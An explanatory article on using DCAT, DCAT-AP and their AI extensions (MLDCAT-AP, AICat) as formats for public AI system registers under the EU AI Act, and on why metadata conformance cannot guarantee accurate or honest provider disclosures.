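# DCAT-AP as a registry format for AI system disclosures: what metadata standards can and cannot guarantee about honest reporting

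## What are DCAT and DCAT-AP, and how do they organise a public catalogue of datasets?

DCAT, the Data Catalog Vocabulary, is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing datasets in catalogues on the web. DCAT-AP is a stricter set of rules for using DCAT, which government data portals in Europe follow so that they can exchange catalogues. A portal describes each dataset that a ministry, agency or city has made available and links to where the data are stored. These descriptions consist of metadata, which are structured statements about a thing, such as its title, owner, date or licence.

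Both standards were developed around government data and only later applied to AI. Extensions of DCAT-AP now cover machine learning models. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a public, machine-readable database of AI systems, and its entries come largely from the companies that supply those systems. It is hard to judge how far a shared format can make such entries true without knowing what the format does for ordinary datasets, which public bodies have used it to describe for more than a decade.

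### Statements in RDF

DCAT builds on RDF, the Resource Description Framework, which is W3C's data model for putting statements on the web. Every RDF statement has a subject, a property and a value. Here is an invented dataset, a list of bridge inspections, in a notation named Turtle:

```
ex:bridges-2025
    a                  dcat:Dataset ;
    dct:title          "Road bridge inspections 2025"@en ;
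    dct:description    "Condition grade of each bridge on national roads"@en ;
    dct:publisher      ex:transport-ministry ;
    dcat:distribution  ex:bridges-2025-csv .
```

ex:bridges-2025-csv
    a                  dcat:Distribution ;
    dcat:accessURL     ex:bridges-download-page ;
    dct:license        ex:open-licence .
```

The example contains eight statements. The first has `ex:bridges-2025` as its subject, "is a" as its property (which Turtle shortens to "a") and `dcat:Dataset` as its value. A semicolon means that the next line has the same subject, and a full stop ends the group. Some values are plain text with a language tag. Others are names of things that can themselves be subjects. For example, the second group describes the file named in the first.

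Each name containing a colon is short for a full web address. `dcat:Dataset` leads to W3C's definition of a dataset, and `dct:title` leads to the definition of a title in Dublin Core, an older vocabulary for describing documents. A vocabulary here is a published set of classes (kinds of thing) and properties for writing such statements. Because the names are web addresses, two unconnected catalogues can use the same property with the same meaning, and a program can merge their statements without first having to match up the property names.

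W3C's *Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT)* (2024) advises publishers to give every dataset, file and service its own global name so that others can link to it and add information about it later. It lists the fact that "anyone can say anything anywhere" among the biggest benefits of linked data. This openness is a strength for a network of open catalogues, but it also means that the data model puts no condition on who may make a statement or what they must know first.

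### The classes of DCAT

W3C arranges DCAT around seven main classes. A Dataset is a collection of data considered apart from its format, such as a ministry's bridge inspections. A Distribution is one concrete form of a Dataset, such as a spreadsheet file. A map file of the same inspections would be a second Distribution of the same Dataset. A Data Service is an interface through which programs can query or select data, for instance to fetch only the bridges of one county. A Catalogue is a collection of descriptions of datasets and services, and W3C treats it as a kind of dataset. The other classes include Resource, the general parent of everything that a catalogue can list, and Dataset Series, which groups related datasets such as the yearly editions of one survey.

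The fifth relevant class is the Catalogue Record. The eight statements above make up an entry, which describes one dataset in a catalogue. A Catalogue Record holds statements about that entry: when the catalogue added it, when somebody last changed it, and where it came from. W3C gives the example of an imaginary dataset that its publisher issued on 5 December 2011 and a catalogue listed on 11 December. The first date belongs to the dataset and the second to its registration. If a portal displays "last modified yesterday" without specifying whether it means the dataset or the entry, a reader cannot know whether the dataset includes new bridge inspections or somebody has corrected a typing error in the entry.

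W3C makes Catalogue Records optional and intends them for provenance, meaning who made or changed something, when and from what. In a register of AI systems, the system, the provider's description of it and the log of when the provider filed that description are likewise separate, so the log can be completely accurate even if the description is wrong.

DCAT itself covers only datasets and data services. W3C recommends defining new subclasses of Resource to list other kinds of things, and an extension can do this for AI systems.

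### From a research institute to a European standard

DCAT began at the Digital Enterprise Research Institute in Ireland. An interest group on electronic government refined it, and W3C's working group on government linked data turned it into a formal standard in January 2014. Version 2 followed in February 2020, adding support for data services and guidance on identifiers, quality information and data citation. Version 3 has been the current standard since 22 August 2024. According to W3C's *DCAT3 implementation report*, its additions include dataset series, support for tracking versions of a resource, and digests for distributions. A digest, or checksum, is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Anyone who downloads the file can compute the code again to see whether the contents have changed. The checksum is one of the few values in a DCAT entry that a reader can test against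 the data without trusting the publisher, but a match proves only that the file is the same one, and it may still contain errors.

Studies commissioned by the European Commission around 2010 found that businesses and citizens had great difficulty finding and reusing public sector information. Part of the Commission's response was a small set of agreed metadata. The first DCAT-AP appeared in September 2013, some months before W3C completed DCAT 1, the standard it profiles. The Commission's semantic interoperability team, SEMIC, maintains DCAT-AP with a working group, and published version 3.0.0 in June 2024 to match DCAT 3. The latest release listed in Interoperable Europe's *Releases for DCAT Application Profile for data portals in Europe solution* is 3.0.1, from October 2025. It changed little. A draft of SEMIC's *Consolidated ChangeLog* for that version records that the editors relaxed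 the limits on three uses of optional properties, and it lists no new required properties.

### What the profile adds

An application profile is a set of rules for using a vocabulary for a particular purpose. DCAT defines properties such as title and licence, but with few exceptions it does not specify how many of each an entry must have. A catalogue can therefore conform to DCAT even if half of its datasets lack a description. DCAT-AP closes part of this gap by classifying properties as mandatory, recommended or optional. Publishers must supply the mandatory properties and should supply the recommended ones if they have the information.

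SEMIC expresses the limits as cardinalities, the minimum and maximum number of values a property may take. A title has cardinality 1..*, meaning one or more, so that a dataset can have titles in several languages. A publisher has 0..1, meaning one or none, and a keyword has 0..*, meaning any number, including none.

SEMIC's table for the Dataset class in version 3.0.0 lists 36 properties. Only two of them, title and description, have a minimum of one.

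| Class | Required in DCAT-AP 3 | Examples of what publishers may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | title, description, publisher | licence, release date, language |
| Dataset | title, description | publisher, contact point, distribution, theme, update frequency |
| Distribution | access address | licence, file format, size, checksum |
| Data Service | title, endpoint address | description, publisher, licence |
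| Catalogue Record | date of last change, link to the thing described | listing date, link to the source record |

By this measure, the bridge inspections could appear in a conforming catalogue with no publisher, contact, licence or link to any data. SEMIC describes the profile as a "minimal common basis", and a low threshold makes it easier for dozens of countries and agencies with different habits to join one network. National versions can have more mandatory fields. The German interior ministry (BMI, 2021) listed six for the German version: the data provider, title, description, a link to the resource, the publishing office or contact, and the licence.

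The profile also requires publishers to fill in certain properties from a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of codes with agreed meanings. Languages, file types and update frequencies come from lists that the EU maintains. Media types come from the internet's official register. Places come from EU lists or, where those have no code for a place, from the geographical database Geonames. The status of a distribution must be one of four values: completed, deprecated, under development or withdrawn. Without shared codes, one office might write "CSV", another "csv file" and a third "comma-separated", and a search for one would miss the other two. But a controlled vocabulary only limits which values a publisher can choose, so a publisher can still mark an unfinished file as "completed".

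DCAT-AP has an annex, DCAT-AP HVD, for datasets with a special legal status. A 2023 EU regulation names categories of "high-value" data, such as weather observations and company registers, that public bodies must make available for reuse, generally free of charge. SEMIC includes in the annex only the additional information that this regulation makes necessary, and leaves everything else to the main profile. One addition is a property named "applicable legislation". Interoperable Europe, the Commission programme in which SEMIC works, proposed it in webinar slides because DCAT-AP had no clear way to state that a dataset answers a legal requirement. In the slides' example, a dataset points to the web address of Regulation 2023/138. The property is now optional in the main profile. Notes from a 2023 meeting at Interoperable Europe (2023) propose a companion property for the category of high-value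 data, with a code list maintained by the EU's Publications Office. National bodies can adopt the whole annex. Lithuania did so with version 2.2.0, and IVPK's *High Value Datasets (DCAT-AP-LT) metadata specification* changes little except the way to cite laws, which differs because Lithuania had not yet adopted the European system of web addresses for legislation. The newest version of the annex, 3.0.1, came out in June 2026, on the same day as new versions of several sister profiles.

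The annex shows how a legal duty enters a metadata format. Legislators create the duty, the maintainers of the format create a field for it, and the publisher fills in the field. An entry that points to the regulation therefore records the publisher's view that the dataset falls under it. If a publisher overlooks or deliberately ignores the duty, the entry lacks the pointer and looks like an entry for a dataset the regulation doesn't cover.

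### The path of one entry

Large portals get most of their entries by harvesting, which means automatically copying entries from other catalogues. We can suppose the transport ministry with the bridge inspections is Swedish, since Swedish officials have described their part of the chain in some detail.

The organisation that owns a dataset, such as a ministry, also writes its catalogue entry, either by hand or with software. *Improving data publishing by open data portal managers and owners* (Stemmer, 2023) reports a typical manual routine, described by one of twenty surveyed portal managers: someone fills in the main metadata fields, chooses a licence, adds the file or a link to it, and publishes. *Linked Open Data* (Svenska kraftnät, 2026) explains that the data platform of Svenska kraftnät, the state agency that runs Sweden's electricity grid, generates its entries automatically and offers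 them at a permanent address for others to collect.

A national portal then collects the metadata. Sweden's portal belongs to Digg, the Agency for Digital Government, whose staff presented their method in the webinar slides *LDES and its Pilots* (SEMIC, 2024). Digg's software fetches one metadata file from each source and splits it into pieces, one for each main item. If an item has no web address as its name, the software sometimes creates one. It computes a fingerprint of each piece to detect changes since the last visit, runs a validation (an automatic test of whether an entry follows its profile's rules) against the Swedish version of DCAT-AP, and sends out error notices. The data stay where they are. Finland's portal also copies only the metadata and links, usually once a day, according to avoindata.suomi.fi's *Harvesting*. *DCAT Application Profile for Data Portals in Switzerland (DCAT-AP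 CH)* (2025), from the Swiss standards association eCH, describes the same arrangement as the rule for data portals in general.

The entry then passes from Digg to data.europa.eu, the official portal for European data, which the Publications Office runs. In April 2024 the portal drew on 183 catalogues. By May 2025 it offered more than 1.4 million datasets, according to the university alliance NEOLAiA (2025), up from roughly one million at the end of 2019. Much of the growth came from adding sources, and the portal is still adding them. According to its own announcement, since 1 July 2026 it has also taken in the geospatial datasets that public authorities publish under INSPIRE, the EU's framework for spatial data.

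At the Publications Office, the bridge entry passes through a series of small programs. A scheduler starts the harvest at intervals that range from hourly to weekly or longer, depending on the source, and an importer fetches the metadata. Because many sources use other formats, a transformer then converts the metadata into RDF that complies with DCAT-AP, using scripts written for each source. If a script puts the contents of one field into the wrong property, the entry gains an error that its author didn't make. Next, the registry gives the entry a new identifier for use within the portal, based on the old one, which it also stores. The Commission's translation software then translates titles and descriptions into other languages. *Piveau* (Kirstein, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the software behind the portal, describes a language tag that marks each translated text as a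 machine translation and gives the original language, so that a careful reader can tell the ministry's wording from the machine translation. Finally, a validator tests the entry against the DCAT-AP rules, another program tests the links to the data, and the portal attaches the results to the dataset as a quality report.

Removing an entry also depends on the source. The importer lists every identifier it finds there, and the portal deletes any of its entries that no longer appear on the list. Digg's staff said their "main headache" was that some source systems keep no record of deletions.

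If the bridge entry contains a mistake, such as the wrong licence, the European portal does not correct it. Its operators explain in the data.europa.eu *Frequently Asked Questions* that they collect data "with the type of licence provided by the source" and have no influence on the source files. In their description of the service, they acknowledge that the original catalogues may contain errors, promise to assess these and report them to the owners, and refer users with licence questions to the publisher. There is also a technical reason not to correct entries locally. In the documentation of SoilWise, a catalogue that harvests in a similar way, the developers point out that the next harvest would overwrite any local change to harvested metadata. They instead attach a note about the inconsistency and ask the author to correct the original. A lasting correction therefore has to be made at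 the ministry, where the entry began, and then harvested again by each catalogue up the chain.

This makes it important to report problems back to the source, but in 2024 Digg listed among its problems that it received no reports from data.europa.eu about how the harvest had gone. The webinar presented a possible solution, which was still being tested at the time. Each source would publish a log of dated events, with one item for every creation, update or deletion of an entry, so that the European portal could fetch only what had changed. A second feed would return the validation results to the member states and explain why a given dataset did not appear in the European portal. Such a feed can report only what a validator can detect, which does not include a licence that is permitted but wrong.

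### What conformance covers

DCAT-AP was designed to help people find data. Its basic use case, according to Interoperable Europe, is searching for datasets across many portals at once. Portals make this possible by exchanging descriptions of their datasets, while each keeps its own internal system. The standard has served this purpose well. For example, a researcher in Portugal can find Swedish bridge inspections without knowing that the Swedish ministry exists.

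The conformance statement in DCAT-AP reflects this purpose. Metadata providers must supply the mandatory properties and use the controlled vocabularies where SEMIC prescribes them. Receivers must be able to process all the listed classes, properties and vocabularies. SEMIC defines processing as accepting incoming data and passing them on transparently to applications and services. The statement does not cover what those applications then do with the data. Digg's staff remarked that DCAT-AP is "a vocabulary, not a protocol" because the statement does not cover the mechanisms of exchange either.

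SEMIC does not require providers to show that a description fits the data, or receivers to check it, so a receiver that passes everything on transparently will pass on false statements as reliably as true ones. This is a sensible division of labour in a network for finding open data. A user who follows the link and finds something other than bridge inspections notices at once, loses a few minutes and can write to the contact address. The publisher seldom gains anything from the error, and users can easily check the data themselves. It is doubtful that either condition holds for AI systems, which may be on a company's servers where readers cannot see them.

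The automatic quality checks have the same limit. According to the method description at data.europa.eu, the portal's quality tool can examine only the metadata the portal has harvested, and errors at the source can make the result wrong.

### Disclosures about AI, and four ways to judge an entry

Companies and public bodies disclose information about AI in several forms. A model card is a short document on what a machine learning model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A system card covers the same points at greater length for a finished product, and often includes the results of safety tests. Datasheets describe the origin and contents of training data, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Incident reports describe harm or malfunction after release. For a register entry, a provider fills in set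 fields about a system for a public database. Most of the other forms are prose for human readers, so the register entry most resembles a dataset's entry on a portal. It can be sound or unsound in four respects.

An entry is well-formed if it follows the format. In April 2024, a test of the new feed on Swedish metadata found an entry from the city of Helsingborg with "2022-02-09" in the file size field. The entry was not well-formed because that field takes a number and the value was a date. A program could detect this error without access to the file.

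An entry is complete if it has every statement that its profile requires. With only a title and a description, the bridge entry would be complete under DCAT-AP 3 but incomplete under the German rules of 2021, which also require a licence and a link.

A catalogue entry is accurate if it matches the facts. Suppose a ministry describes a file as containing a grade for each bridge on national roads, but the file leaves out three hundred of them. Nothing in the entry reveals the omission. To find it, somebody has to open the file and compare it with a second list of bridges.

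An entry is honest if its author does not mean it to mislead. The official who mistakenly believed that the file covered every bridge wrote an inaccurate entry honestly. An accurate but dishonest entry is more awkward for a register. For example, a company that sells recruitment software might truthfully describe it as a tool that "organises job applications", but leave out that it also ranks the applicants because it knows that the ranking would draw regulators' attention. If the form has no separate field for ranking, the entry is well-formed and complete, and every statement in it is accurate.

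## How can an AI system be described in the same vocabulary?

DCAT has no class for AI, but W3C allows extensions to it. SEMIC wrote one for machine learning models, called MLDCAT-AP, and three researchers in Dublin wrote one for whole AI systems, called AICat. A model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. A system is the product built around one or more models, such as recruitment software, with its screens, its data connections and the purpose for which a company sells it.

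The distinction matters legally because the AI Act's duty to register in the public EU database applies to systems, while separate documentation duties apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Even an excellent description of a model can leave out most of what the database requires, such as who sells the finished product and in which countries.

### MLDCAT-AP, a profile for models

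SEMIC developed the profile with OpenML, an open platform where researchers share datasets and the results of machine learning experiments. Version 1.0.0 came out of a pilot with OpenML in January 2023, according to Interoperable Europe's *MLDCAT-AP*. Interoperable Europe still described the profile as a prototype when it announced its *Introductory webinar on MLDCAT-AP* (2024). The AI Act shaped the next versions. Version 2.0.0 added a class for risks in June 2024, and version 2.1.0 added benchmarks, hardware and environmental impact in February 2025. In September 2025, version 3.0.0 added elements of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. SEMIC published the current version, 3.1.0, as a candidate recommendation in May 2026, and Interoperable Europe lists its release date as 3 June.

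This history has left the profile uneven. Some properties suit a website where researchers share experiments, such as a dataset's "visibility" setting, for which the suggested options include "All my friends". Others follow official documents on AI almost word for word.

The central class in SEMIC's *MLDCAT-AP* (2026) is Machine Learning Model, defined as "a file that has been trained to recognize certain types of patterns". Six of its 49 properties are mandatory: name, identifier, version, creation date, file and training dataset. The other 43 are optional and include the description, provider, licence, intended use, limitations and known biases. An entry can therefore be complete without stating who is responsible for the model or what it is for.

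SEMIC prints a reference to the AI Act or the Code of Practice beside many properties, but only the cardinality makes a property mandatory in the profile. Intended use has references to the Code and to two annexes of the Act, yet it is optional because its cardinality is 0..*. Version has no legal reference, but its cardinality of 1 makes it mandatory. A provider may still have to give a regulator the information in an optional property under the Act, but a catalogue that follows MLDCAT-AP will accept the entry without it. SEMIC's summary at the end of the document also contradicts the detailed tables in a few places. For example, the date of the last change to a catalogue record is mandatory in the table and optional in the summary.

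Most of the legal references are to Annexes XI, XII and XIII of the Act, which cover the technical documentation of general-purpose models, the information their providers must give to companies building on them, and the criteria for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. None of the references are to Annex VIII, which lists what providers must enter in the EU database.

Four other classes support the description of a model:

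- **File** is the model in a form that a computer can load. Its format, identifier, title and download address are mandatory, and a checksum is optional.
- **Dataset** works as in DCAT-AP, except that it has a third mandatory property, the date when somebody collected the data. Optional text properties cover where the data came from, how the provider cleaned them, how it dealt with bias, and how it searched for unsuitable sources such as illegal content.
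- **Quality Measurement** sounds like a score for the model but describes a dataset. It pairs a type of measure with a value, for instance the number of missing values in a table.
- **Harm Risk** uses the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A title and a description are mandatory. Probability, severity and mitigation are optional, so a risk can appear in a catalogue without either half of its own definition.

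Every distribution of a dataset must have at least one quality measurement, but a dataset doesn't need a distribution. A company that keeps its training data secret can therefore enter a dataset with the title "Web data", the description "Text from public websites" and a single collection date. This satisfies the rule that a model must have a training dataset, without requiring a quality measurement.

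### AICat and the registration fields

*AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) uses the short factual items in Annex VIII, and some details about models from Annex XII, to set out sixteen questions that a catalogue of AI systems should be able to answer, such as who provides a system and in which countries it is available. It then matches each question to a property, reusing existing ones where possible. The system's trade name uses the Dublin Core title property. The properties for provider and deployer come from the AI Risk Ontology, an earlier vocabulary by the same researchers. Those for market status and countries come from the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which covers concepts from EU digital law. The specification, *AI Catalogue Application Profile (AICat)* (Lewis, Golpayegani and Pandit, 2024), therefore defines only one new class, for a catalogue of AI, and two new properties,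 which list a system or a model in it.

AICat represents a system's intended purpose differently from the other fields, as a policy written in an extension of ODRL, W3C's language for permissions and prohibitions. Annex VIII requires a description of the purpose, which most designers would store as a sentence. A policy has its own web address and terms, so a program can compare the policies of two systems.

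The researchers left out the system's operating logic, the instructions for use and the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect people's rights. They explain that these items are descriptive and lacked official guidelines. Their mapping also has no property for two other items in the 2024 text of the annex: the certificate that some systems need from an outside testing body, and a provider's grounds for deciding that a system in a listed high-risk area is not high-risk. This selection is reasonable for a search tool, because names, countries and dates are easy to search. The omissions matter more to a reader who wants to judge a provider's honesty, because the certificate is one of the few items that somebody other than the provider produces, and an outsider could dispute the grounds for an exemption.

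AICat also doesn't make any property mandatory. The paper includes a sample rule in SHACL, the W3C language for testing RDF data, that requires every system to have at least one provider. But it doesn't adopt such rules, again because guidance on the AI Act was still pending. For now, nobody can judge an AICat entry incomplete, because there is no list of required properties to check it against.

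### Proctify, an invented exam supervisor

The paper's example is Proctify, a fictional system from a fictional company, AIEduX. It watches students through their cameras during online exams. A toolkit from another supplier extracts the position of the head, the direction of the gaze and the location of points on the face. A model that AIEduX trained on its own dataset then decides whether the student is behaving suspiciously. A shortened and corrected version of the entry looks like this:

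```
ex:catalogue
    a                     aicat:Catalog ;
    aicat:system          ex:proctify ;
    aicat:model           ex:behaviour-model ;
    dcat:dataset          ex:behaviour-data .

ex:proctify
    a                     airo:AISystem ;
    dct:title             "Proctify"@en ;
    airo:isProvidedBy     ex:aiedux ;
    tech:hasMarketAvailabilityStatus  tech:MarketAvailable ;
    dpv:hasCountry        ex:italy ;
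    odrl:hasPolicy        ex:proctify-policy ;
    airo:hasModel         ex:behaviour-model .

ex:behaviour-model
    a                     airo:AIModel ;
    dct:title             "SusBehavedModel"@en ;
    dct:issued            "2024-02-15"^^xsd:date ;
    airo:hasTrainingData  ex:behaviour-data .

ex:behaviour-data
    a                     dcat:Dataset , airo:Data ;
    dct:title             "SusBehavedDataSet"@en .
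```

The first group describes the company's catalogue. Its opening lines name the catalogue and assign it to AICat's new class. The next two lines list one system and one model using AICat's new properties, and the last line lists a dataset using a property that DCAT already had.

The second group is the entry for the system. The provider follows the class and the title, and is a link rather than plain text so that several systems can share one description of AIEduX. The next two lines give the market status, with a value from a fixed list, and the country, Italy. The policy line leads to the intended purpose, and the last line connects the system to the model inside it.

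The third group gives the model a class, a title and a release date. The ending `^^xsd:date` marks the value as a date, so a program can sort by it. The group's final line links the model to its training data. The fourth group describes that data. Its comma separates two classes that both apply to the item, which is a dataset in DCAT and data in the AI Risk Ontology.

The main advantage of an entry like this one over a prose model card is that it links the system to its model and the model to its dataset. If somebody discovers that the training data include hardly any students who wear glasses, a regulator could search many catalogues at once for every system in Italy whose model was trained on that dataset. With prose model cards, somebody would have to read them all, and different companies might use different names for the same data.

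The version printed in the paper needed corrections, even though specialists wrote it about a system they had made up themselves. The catalogue lists `ex:proctify`, but the system's entry begins with `:proctify`, and the paper never defines what the bare colon stands for. It doesn't define the abbreviation `odrl:` either. A program that reads Turtle would stop at either error. A third error is harder to notice: the abbreviation `dcat:` leads to the web page that documents DCAT instead of the address of the vocabulary. The resulting names are acceptable web addresses, but they aren't the ones W3C assigned, so a portal searching for W3C's Dataset class would not find the dataset.

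Even the corrected entry leaves out a lot. In the paper's listing, which is a summary, the policies have a type but no terms, so the intended purpose is still unstated. The listing also omits the other supplier's toolkit, the part that analyses students' faces. AICat has a way to list the toolkit as a second component, but a reader could not tell from the entry that it is missing. AICat has no property for how often Proctify suspects somebody who has done nothing wrong, which is probably the number a student would want most.

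### Datasets and AI systems side by side

The table compares what publishers can state about a dataset in DCAT-AP, a model in MLDCAT-AP and a system in AICat. AICat has no required properties, so its column lists only the information AICat covers.

| Information | DCAT-AP dataset | MLDCAT-AP model | AICat system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | title (required) | name (required) | trade name |
| Content or purpose | description (required) | description, intended use (optional) | intended purpose, as a policy |
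| Responsible party | publisher (optional) | provider, creator (optional) | provider, deployer |
| Version | version (optional) | version (required) | none |
| Access | distribution (optional) | downloadable file (required) | none |
| Origin | provenance (optional) | training dataset (required) | training, validation and test data |
| Licence | on the distribution (optional) | licence (optional) | on each model |
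| Place | area the data cover (optional) | none | countries where the system is available |
| Change | update frequency, date of last change (optional) | date of last change (optional) | market status |
| Performance | none | evaluation results, benchmarks (optional) | none |
| Possible harm | none | risks (optional) | none |

The dataset fields for names, dates and responsible parties carry over easily to AI systems, but access is harder to carry over. A reader who doubts a dataset's description can usually open the file and check it. MLDCAT-AP keeps this option for models that anyone can download, but an AICat entry has no link for trying the system. Dataset fields don't cover performance or possible harm because these depend on how people use a system, and both are optional in the one profile that includes them.

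### Free text where comparison matters most

MLDCAT-AP records a model's biases, the provenance of its data, its evaluation results and the probability of a risk as literals, so any text or number is valid. One provider might give the probability of a harm as "0.02", another as "low" and a third as "unlikely in normal use". All three values conform, but a program cannot rank them.

In MLDCAT-AP, a model's evaluation scores have to go into free text. The model's description can link to a benchmark, a standard test on which developers compare models, but the Benchmark class has only one property, a title. The profile does have a structured class for scores, with properties for the value, the sample size and the standard deviation. However, that class belongs to the part of the profile that describes OpenML experiments, which SEMIC calls runs, and no property connects a run to a Machine Learning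 Model. The figures for the energy used in training are also attached to runs.

In *AIDOC-AP*, Neumaier, Dam and Kovac (2026) faced the same choice between text and structure when they designed a profile for a much longer document, the technical documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They divided the annex into 22 requirements and more than 50 questions, and tried the profile on one system, which forecasts energy demand. An engineer took about ten hours to turn the developers' paperwork into 364 RDF statements, with the intended purpose recorded as one line of text.

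Harshvardhan Pandit, one of AICat's designers, reviewed the paper and called this bad practice, adding that MLDCAT-AP does it too. Pandit argued that if two purposes are only strings of text, nobody can record that one is a broader version of the other, although many duties under the AI Act depend on the purpose. Neumaier and colleagues accepted the criticism in their published reply but said they had used text because providers currently document their systems that way. The journal asked for a major revision. One anonymous reviewer had found that settings in the published code differed from those in the paper, and another objected that the team used language models to estimate how well the profile covered the annex.

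Fixed choices also make evasive reporting harder. The company that describes its recruitment software as a tool that "organises job applications" has entered nothing false. If the form had a yes-or-no field for whether the system ranks applicants, the company would have to admit the ranking or enter a falsehood. The company could still lie, but a regulator could later prove that a "no" was wrong, which is much harder with a vague sentence.

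Such fields are feasible, since *LanguageDCAT-AP* makes several of them mandatory. It extends MLDCAT-AP for the Common European Language Data Space, an EU project on sharing language data. Providers of a language model must state whether it contains personal data and whether it contains sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions, choosing each answer from a fixed list.

In its guidance on controlled vocabularies, SEMIC reserves the strictest requirements for what a machine can verify. Where a check would need a human, the requirement should be weaker, "even if the intention is to be very strict". This keeps the written rules in line with the automatic tests, but it also means that a field may be optional because it is hard to check rather than because it is unimportant.

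### Online models and moving systems

Many of the most capable models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, are available only as online services, and their developers keep the model files private. MLDCAT-AP has a property that links a Data Service, the class for online interfaces, to the model it serves. But the entry for that model must still include a file with a download address. A developer can break the rule by leaving out the file, or enter an address that leads to a product page or login screen, which makes the entry less accurate even though it looks better.

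The profile's origins help explain why it defines a model as a file. SEMIC's three worked examples of models come from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the European Open Science Cloud, a research network. Language specialists needed a looser definition, so LanguageDCAT-AP replaces the file with a distribution, makes the training dataset optional and has a separate class for language services, such as online translation tools. The extension is more flexible but somewhat less compatible with MLDCAT-AP, because an entry without training data would fail MLDCAT-AP's rule for models.

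Change over time is a problem for both kinds of model. The energy forecasting system in the AIDOC-AP trial trains on new data every day. Under MLDCAT-AP, its entry would have one version and one creation date, which somebody would have to update daily, by hand or with software. If a model is downloadable, readers can use the optional checksum to detect whether the file still matches the entry. An online service gives them no file to check, so the provider can replace the model behind the same web address without the entry changing.

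A system can also change while its model stays the same. A university that uses Proctify might lower the threshold at which the software reports a student. The model, its training data and its version number would not change, but many more students would face accusations. Neither profile has a property for such settings, and the university, as deployer, may not be the party that maintains the entry.

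### Croissant, Hugging Face and SPDX

Developers of machine learning models already publish metadata in other formats, mostly for practical reasons unrelated to the AI Act.

Croissant describes datasets only. The industry consortium MLCommons designed it so that machine learning software can load a dataset without custom code. It extends the Dataset class of schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines read, and its files are in JSON-LD, a way of writing RDF in JSON. Croissant complements DCAT-AP, which helps people find datasets, and SEMIC suggests that an MLDCAT-AP entry can point directly to a Croissant file. Croissant's links to outside code lists are still under development. *Semantic Croissant, CDIF and AI-Driven Data Annotations* (Tykhonov, 2026) presents work on connecting it to controlled vocabularies.

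Hugging Face attaches metadata to each model and dataset on its site, which lets users filter by task, language or licence. Golpayegani and colleagues found in 2024 that this metadata was in JSON and did not use a standardised vocabulary. They also noted that the site's demonstration apps, which are closer to finished systems than models are, had no structured metadata. The AI Act has the opposite priority, because its registration rules apply to finished systems.

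SPDX began around 2010 as a format for exchanging licence and copyright information about software packages. Companies now also use it for security, listing the components of each product so that they can find every product that contains a faulty one. Version 3, from 2024, added an AI profile, which treats a model as another software package and can link it to the datasets used in training and testing. Its data model is in RDF, like DCAT's. Some of its fields are more restrictive than MLDCAT-AP's. The risk assessment takes one of four levels, from low to serious, and the field for whether a model used sensitive personal information takes "yes", "no" or "no assertion". The "no assertion" option helps with honest reporting because readers can distinguish a supplier that declined to answer from one that overlooked the question.

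None of the three formats includes the market details that Annex VIII requires, such as the countries where a provider offers a system. They could in principle be combined with DCAT. Golpayegani and colleagues proposed merging AICat with SEMIC's MLDCAT-AP because the SEMIC profile has the Commission's backing but would need a class for AI systems before it could serve the EU database.

### Adoption so far

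Known use of these profiles is mostly in research and publicly funded projects. SEMIC runs a survey on who uses its specifications, according to Interoperable Europe's *Specifications*. In October 2025 it was still inviting organisations to take part in pilots of MLDCAT-AP, according to Interoperable Europe's *The participation of the SEMIC Team at the Endorse Conference* (2025). A webinar in May 2026 addressed the EU's AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers for developing AI. AI-on-Demand, a European catalogue that gathers metadata from Hugging Face, OpenML and other sites, offers it through its own interface. AICat's specification is still a draft, numbered 0.1 and last changed in September 2024.

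The best-documented case is AI4EOSC, a platform on which scientists build and share models. Its pilot with SEMIC ended in August 2025. The platform now offers its metadata in MLDCAT-AP through automatic conversion, so its users didn't have to change anything. Heredia, López García and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4EOSC* that this is a strength, because researchers rarely maintain good metadata by hand and the platform should therefore enforce the standard for them. They also report that three scientific communities use the platform in production. The pilot shows that an existing catalogue can adopt the format with little effort.

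However, the conversion starts from what scientists enter in the fields listed in AI4EOSC's *AI modules metadata*. They must supply a title, a one-line summary, tags, and keywords for the category, task, software library and data type, though the tags and keywords can be empty. A longer description, a link to the training dataset and references to the training run are optional. The form has no field for bias, risk or evaluation results, so scientists can mention a known weakness in their model only in the free text.

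## What must providers enter in the EU database for high-risk AI systems, and who checks it?

Legislators decided what providers must enter in the EU database and wrote it into the AI Act, whereas AI4EOSC's operators chose what to ask scientists about their models. Article 49 determines who must register, Annex VIII lists what they must enter, and Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up the database and publish most of its contents. In July 2026, before the database existed, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the list and postponed many of the Act's other rules.

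The database is for AI systems in the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement. A system in one of these areas is high-risk if it does one of the tasks listed in the annex, such as filtering job applications. Other AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, but Article 49 doesn't require their providers to register them in the database.

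### Who registers, and in which part

Under the amended law, which the European Commission's *Article 49* reproduces, a provider of recruitment software, for example, must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. A provider outside the EU can do this through its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts for it. Any provider can have someone else submit the entry, as long as the entry names them. The database also holds the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for the registration and have legal authority to represent the company, so a regulator with doubts about an entry knows whom to contact.

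Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register too. They select the provider's entry and add their own, with their contact details, a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment and, where the law requires one, a summary of a study of the risks to personal data. A private employer that uses high-risk recruitment software need not register, although a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* allows it to do so voluntarily. The public will be able to look up which companies sell recruitment software and which ministries use it, but probably not which private employers use it.

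Some entries are not public. Entries for systems intended for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, go into national registers instead. Companies that test a high-risk system under real conditions before selling it also register the test, but the public can see that entry only if the company agrees.

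The European Commission's *Annex VIII* gives the current list of fields. The table compares three kinds of entry by a provider.

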